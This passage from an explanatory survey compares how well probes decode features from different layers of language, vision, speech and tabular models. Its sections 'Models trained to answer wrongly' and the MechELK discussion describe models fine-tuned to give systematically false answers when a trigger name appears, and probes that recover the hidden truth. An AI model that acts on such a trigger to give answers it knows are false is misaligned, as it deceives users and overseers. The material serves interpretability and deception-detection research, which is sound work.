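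In these models, each position in the text has its own vector, and a mechanism called attention copies information between positions. The data processing inequality applies to the vectors at all positions together, but a probe often reads only one. Its accuracy can therefore rise with depth as attention brings in information from other positions, or fall while the feature remains at another position. Narrow layers explain some of the loss in AlexNet but not here, because the vectors usually have the same length at every layer.

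A middle layer also has more uses than the last one. Its vector at one position helps predict the next token, and through attention it can also help later positions predict tokens further on. The last layer's vector is used only to predict the next token. A feature that matters for the next paragraph but not for the next word is therefore useful in the middle layers but not in the last.

### Middle layers make better text embeddings

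Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, took embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) from every layer of several language models and tested them on 32 text classification, clustering and ranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, BERT, which fills in missing words, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results could explain some of a 2% advantage, but is unlikely to explain a 16% one.

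Skean and colleagues relate these results to how evenly a layer spreads its activity over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total squared activity along direction i, the entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 1 bit when two directions have equal shares and 0.08 bits when one has 99% and the other 1%. In Pythia, the entropy of the token vectors within a text dips in the middle layers, roughly where the embeddings work best. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba's varies less across layers than Pythia's.

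Compression in Pythia thus correlates with better embeddings, whereas in the tunnels of image classifiers it correlated with worse transfer to new classes. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters. The entropy can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish noise from signal.

In four vision transformers (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), however, the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet kept improving up to the final layers. Probes on AIM, which predicts an image one patch at a time as a language model predicts text, did best in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that this autoregressive training drives the middle-layer peak in both language and vision.

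Their own results are evidence against this simple explanation. BERT is not autoregressive, yet its middle layers also outperform its last one. They also tested the language models on 32 tasks that the models had not been pretrained for, but tested the vision models only on ImageNet classification, which ViT had been trained to do. Isolating the effect of the training method would require training the same architecture on the same data in both ways, then testing both networks on the same set of new tasks.

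### Linear structure is clearest in the middle

The survey by Lee and colleagues finds a similar pattern for single features. In language models, probes for sentiment and interventions that change it work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Probe accuracy for dates and places levels off about halfway through. A study of hallucination, flattery, refusal and other behaviours had most success at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. But researchers have found nonlinear features, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, most often in the last layer.

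Theory suggests the opposite, because the known proofs of linearity apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Part of the explanation may be that the proofs cover features that directly determine the next token, such as whether it should be "king" or "queen", while probes often test properties of a whole passage, such as sentiment, which affect any one token only slightly. This would explain why sentiment doesn't have to be linear in the last layer, but not why it is linear in the middle layers.

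How often a fact appears in the training data also matters. In one study the survey describes, a linear map could turn a country's representation into its capital's, but not a company's into its chief executive's. Such maps tended to exist for pairs that often occurred together in the training text. A layer can therefore encode one relation linearly but not another.

### Word identity fades and grammar stays

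In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured how well two features of a word could be decoded from each layer of 25 language models. The features were its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walks" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. At every layer they fitted a linear probe and a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units. The texts were in six languages, and the models had up to eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

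| Feature | Linear probe, first layers | Linear probe, last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma, most models | 80–100% | Lower in every model |
| Lemma, DeBERTa-v3-Large | 90% | 30% |
| Lemma, Turkish | 95% | 25% |
| Inflection, most models | 90–100% | 90–100% |

Decoding lemmas accurately from the first layers requires little learning, because those layers have barely altered the vector that represents the word. Later layers have to replace information about the current word with information about the next one. Inflection may remain decodable because it restricts what can follow, as a plural subject restricts the form of the verb.

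The nonlinear probe's accuracy for lemmas fell less steeply than the linear probe's, so the later layers partly re-encode the lemma in a nonlinear form. The rest of the information may not be lost, because the nonlinear probe had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lemmas, and a wider probe might have recovered more. For inflection, the two probes scored almost the same at every layer, as expected if the encoding is linear throughout.

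In some of these models, one or two directions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers, but probes can still decode inflection from those layers with over 90% accuracy in most languages.

### In vision, the best layer depends on the task

Few vision models are trained specifically to separate objects from their background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 pretrained models for this ability, using a linear probe at each layer to classify small patches of a photograph as object or background. Probes on the best models reached about 98% accuracy. The same architectures with random weights did much worse, so training enhanced the feature.

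Probe accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked near the middle. In some models it then dropped, but the curves were fairly flat. Probes on early layers did better than chance on ordinary photographs, but fell to about chance on images in which random textures or colours filled the object and the background. They had apparently relied on textures that often go with objects. For harder cues, such as which side of a curved boundary bulges outwards, some later layers did better than the layer that was best on photographs. The ranking of the layers therefore depended on the test images.

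Combining layers gives another way to see what the last one lacks. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, select layers one at a time. Their method fits a linear regression to each layer, picks the best, and then looks for the layer that explains most of the remaining error without repeating what it already has. They join the selected layers' activations and fit a linear classifier to the result. For a frozen DINOv2 model, they compared three selected layers with the last layer alone and with the last three joined:

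| Task | Last layer | Last three layers | Three selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of car | 49.4% | 50.1% | 60.1% |
| Species of bird | 76.3% | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Textures | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Scenes | 68.5% | 70.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| A subset of ImageNet | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.2% |

Using three layers gives the classifier three times as many inputs, but that doesn't explain the improvement on cars, because using the last three layers hardly helped. Earlier layers must make something about cars easier to use. For textures, almost all of the improvement came from having more layers near the end.

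These gains may overstate how much information the last layer lacks. Batra and colleagues trained every classifier for 15 passes through the data at a single learning rate, and they report that classifiers on the selected layers also learned faster. A linear classifier that has not finished training misses features with little variance, even if a fully trained one could decode them. Training the last-layer classifier to convergence would show how much of the ten-point gap for cars remains.

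The choice of layers also varied with the pretraining. Models trained only on ImageNet mostly needed late layers. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, the method chose layers 4 to 6 of 12 for cars. The last layer alone sometimes did better than the combination when the new task was nearly the same as the pretraining task. In two models trained on ImageNet labels, it did slightly better on the ImageNet subset, and in one of them it also did better on a set of dog breeds drawn from ImageNet.

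Morik, Ciernik and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion*, which covers 19 datasets and nine models. They used a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer. The last layer was enough for tasks close to the pretraining data, while medical and satellite images gained most from middle layers. According to *Vertical Fusion* (2026), the middle layers of a vision transformer often correctly classify the images that its last layer gets wrong. So a middle layer can be useful when combined with other layers, even if it is worse on average.

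In speech models, using earlier layers can improve accuracy substantially. With Wav2Vec 2.0, a model trained on unlabelled recordings, Batra and colleagues raised accuracy at detecting fake speech from 90.9% to 98.8% by using the first four layers. For recognising the speaker's emotion, their method chose layers 5 to 8, and accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.1%. Synthesis artefacts are fine acoustic details, and a speech model's training gives little reason for them to be kept through to the last layer.

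### Recognising unfamiliar images

A classifier should flag images unlike those it was trained on. Detecting such images is a good test of suppression, because the evidence may be a property that the classifier learned to ignore, such as blur.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared the layers of seven kinds of vision model. They applied each model's own output layer to its earlier layers and treated low confidence as a sign that the image was unfamiliar. For most models, the last layer was the best single layer for detecting unfamiliar images. But the comparison favours the last layer, because the output layer was trained only on that layer's activations. A new probe trained on a middle layer might get more from it.

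Averaging the confidence scores of several layers worked better than using any single layer in CLIP, but did so much less reliably in other models. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that a CLIP model accepted as familiar (lower is better), with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Last layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 30.7% | 16.0% |
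| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Scenes from the SUN collection | 37.4% | 45.6% |

The combination helped most with textures and worsened results on one set of scenes. Earlier layers also did well on textures in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of an ImageNet classifier and measured how closely an image's features resembled the average for its predicted class.

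In the vision transformer, the last layer was the best at detecting both objects from outside ImageNet's classes and drawings or sculptures of familiar objects. Earlier layers were better at detecting textures and photographs corrupted by noise, blur or similar effects. In plots of the features at layers 4 and 7, the corrupted photographs formed clusters by type of corruption, while at the last layer they mostly overlapped with the clean ones.

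The plots are consistent with the usual shrinking of differences within a class, so a type of corruption could still be linearly decodable from the last layer even though it no longer forms a cluster there. Probing each layer for the type of corruption would show whether it is. Adding earlier layers improved detection on every dataset, including those where the last layer was the best single layer.

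### Tabular models keep what they had

A *tabular foundation model* is a transformer that receives a table with labelled rows, such as a hospital's patient records, and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Unlike language models, these models don't predict the next word, and their developers usually pretrain them on artificial tables. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) examined six of them on 49 classification tasks in *Is One Layer Enough?*.

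Balef and colleagues fitted linear probes for the label at individual layers and applied each one, unchanged, to the other layers. Probes from early layers worked better on later layers than probes from late layers did on earlier ones. If layer 2 contains a useful feature p, and layer 5 contains both p and a new feature q, then a probe fitted to layer 2 uses p, which is also present at layer 5. A probe fitted to layer 5 uses q as well, so it fails at layer 2, where q is missing. Balef and colleagues conclude that each layer adds features and preserves the earlier ones.

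This contrasts with language models, but it is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the label is the target feature, which usually becomes more decodable with depth. The probes did not test for information that the prediction ignores, such as the value of an irrelevant column, so that information might still become less decodable in later layers.

The models also resemble language models in that their early layers contain useful information that the original output layer can't decode. Balef and colleagues got poor predictions when they applied the original output layer to early layers, but good ones when they trained a separate output layer for each depth. Much of the later computation seems to refine earlier results, since a model that applied a single layer repeatedly did about as well as a six-layer model while using a fifth of the parameters.

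### Models trained to answer wrongly

If later layers suppress what the output does not need, a model trained to give false answers might lose the true ones before its final layer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight pretrained language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

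They then fitted linear probes for the correct answer, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on prompts with Bob. The probes could therefore not learn the mistakes or how to correct them. In the hardest version, they fitted the probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success as

gap recovered = (A − A_low) / (A_high − A_low)

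where A is the probe's AUC for the correct answer. A_high is the AUC of a probe fitted to the last layer on Alice's prompts. A_low is that of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, which does badly because Bob's answers are often wrong. Averaged over models and datasets, A_low was 0.53, A_high was 0.87 and the best type of probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. On questions of ordinary difficulty it recovered 89%.

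These results come from an early or middle layer, usually the first where a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's questions. Probes from later layers sometimes matched the model's false output instead of the truth. But the last layer still held information about the truth. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a new probe to it using correct answers to Bob's questions, the probe scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

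A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a middle layer contains only t, the true answer, and the last layer contains both t and o, the answer the model is about to give. On Alice's prompts t and o are always equal, so a probe fitted to the last layer may use either. If o has more variance than t, a probe with a penalty on large weights will mostly use o, and will then give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. A probe fitted to the middle layer can only use t. The last-layer probe therefore transfers badly because o is also present there, even though t is as decodable as it was in the middle layer.

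Some of Bob's mistakes depend on the truth. For example, a model has to work out a sum to determine whether its first digit is one too high. But a model can reproduce other mistakes without working out the correct answer. Bob judges whether a review was positive only by checking for words from a fixed list, and whether one sentence contradicts another only by looking for words such as "not". The best probe still recovered 92% and 86% of the gap on these tasks, so the models apparently computed correct answers that their output didn't reflect.

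The set-up makes this outcome more likely than it might be elsewhere. Each model must use the same weights to answer Alice's questions correctly, so it needs some way to find the truth, and it may run that computation whichever name it is given. Most of the fine-tuning also restricted how the weights could change. When Mallen and colleagues let all the weights change, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69% in a comparison that left out the largest model. Varying the wording of the questions lowered the average across all types of probe from 63% to 41% in one model, although the best type lost only four points.

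*MechELK* (2026) suggests that later layers suppress knowledge when a model deceives. It selects the most informative layer for each question, usually one between layers 12 and 20 of 32. On a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, a second group of selected layers falls between 24 and 28, which the paper interprets as a sign of suppression. But if those layers are the most informative for some questions, the knowledge is easy to decode there, so the result is weak evidence that they suppress it.

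### Can probes catch a model's mistakes?

Mallen and colleagues deliberately created a gap between their models' knowledge and output. It is harder to establish whether ordinary models have such a gap, because a probe fitted to correct answers might learn something other than the model's knowledge.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 multiple-choice questions to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. For each question they appended each candidate answer in turn, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one. The average of these differences is the direction. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose state lay furthest along it. For comparison, they also chose the candidate whose text the model considered most probable.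 These are the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Most probable answer | Answer chosen by the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 44.4% | 66.5% |

The gains were even larger on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The most probable answer was right 29% to 40% of the time, and using the direction raised accuracy to between 72% and 81%.

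The comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The probability of an answer's text depends on its length and phrasing as well as its truth, so it is a poor measure of which answer the model would give if asked. The direction also comes from labelled examples, and it may reflect habits of the people who wrote the right and wrong options. A direction found with ARC questions helped on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA, which fits this suspicion.

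Armstrong and colleagues suggest instead that models represent correctness separately for different kinds of task, because the directions are nearly perpendicular. They report that *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also found probes that transferred only between similar tasks and drew a similar conclusion. But nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

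It is also uncertain whether the best layer lies about two thirds of the way through, because Armstrong and colleagues searched only from 60% of the depth onwards, and one model did best at the first layer they tried. The paper has since appeared as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so Armstrong and colleagues seem to have changed their minds about the main conclusion.

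A fairer comparison also has to account for the subject of each question, because a hidden state reveals the subject and some subjects are easier than others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% in three categories of question. If the categories were equally large, a probe that detected only the category could predict "right" for the first and "wrong" for the others, and would be correct about 70% of the time without using any information about the particular answer.

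Using the hidden state improved accuracy by 2.4 points overall compared with the best predictor that used only the prompt, which is within the noise. On obscure questions, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The paper finds a much clearer signal for whether the model will refuse to answer or make something up. The last layers have to encode that decision because the model makes it, whereas whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model.

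*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a predictor that already uses signals from the language model's output, such as the model's confidence in each word.

| Task | Gain in AUC, Qwen | Gain in AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Does an identifier exist in a database? | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but the first two are tiny. On the identifier task, a predictor given only the identifier already scored 0.98 for Qwen, leaving little room for improvement. Probes on hidden states alone also scored higher on this task than on the multiple-choice questions, even though they added less on the identifiers. A probe's high score on its own can therefore be weak evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the output.

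The best way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that run their activations through the same layers several times. Early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated any answer, hidden states added little to a prediction that already took the question's difficulty into account. But they still distinguished successful attempts from failed ones at the same question. Difficulty can't explain that difference, so the hidden states must contain some information about how the attempt is going.
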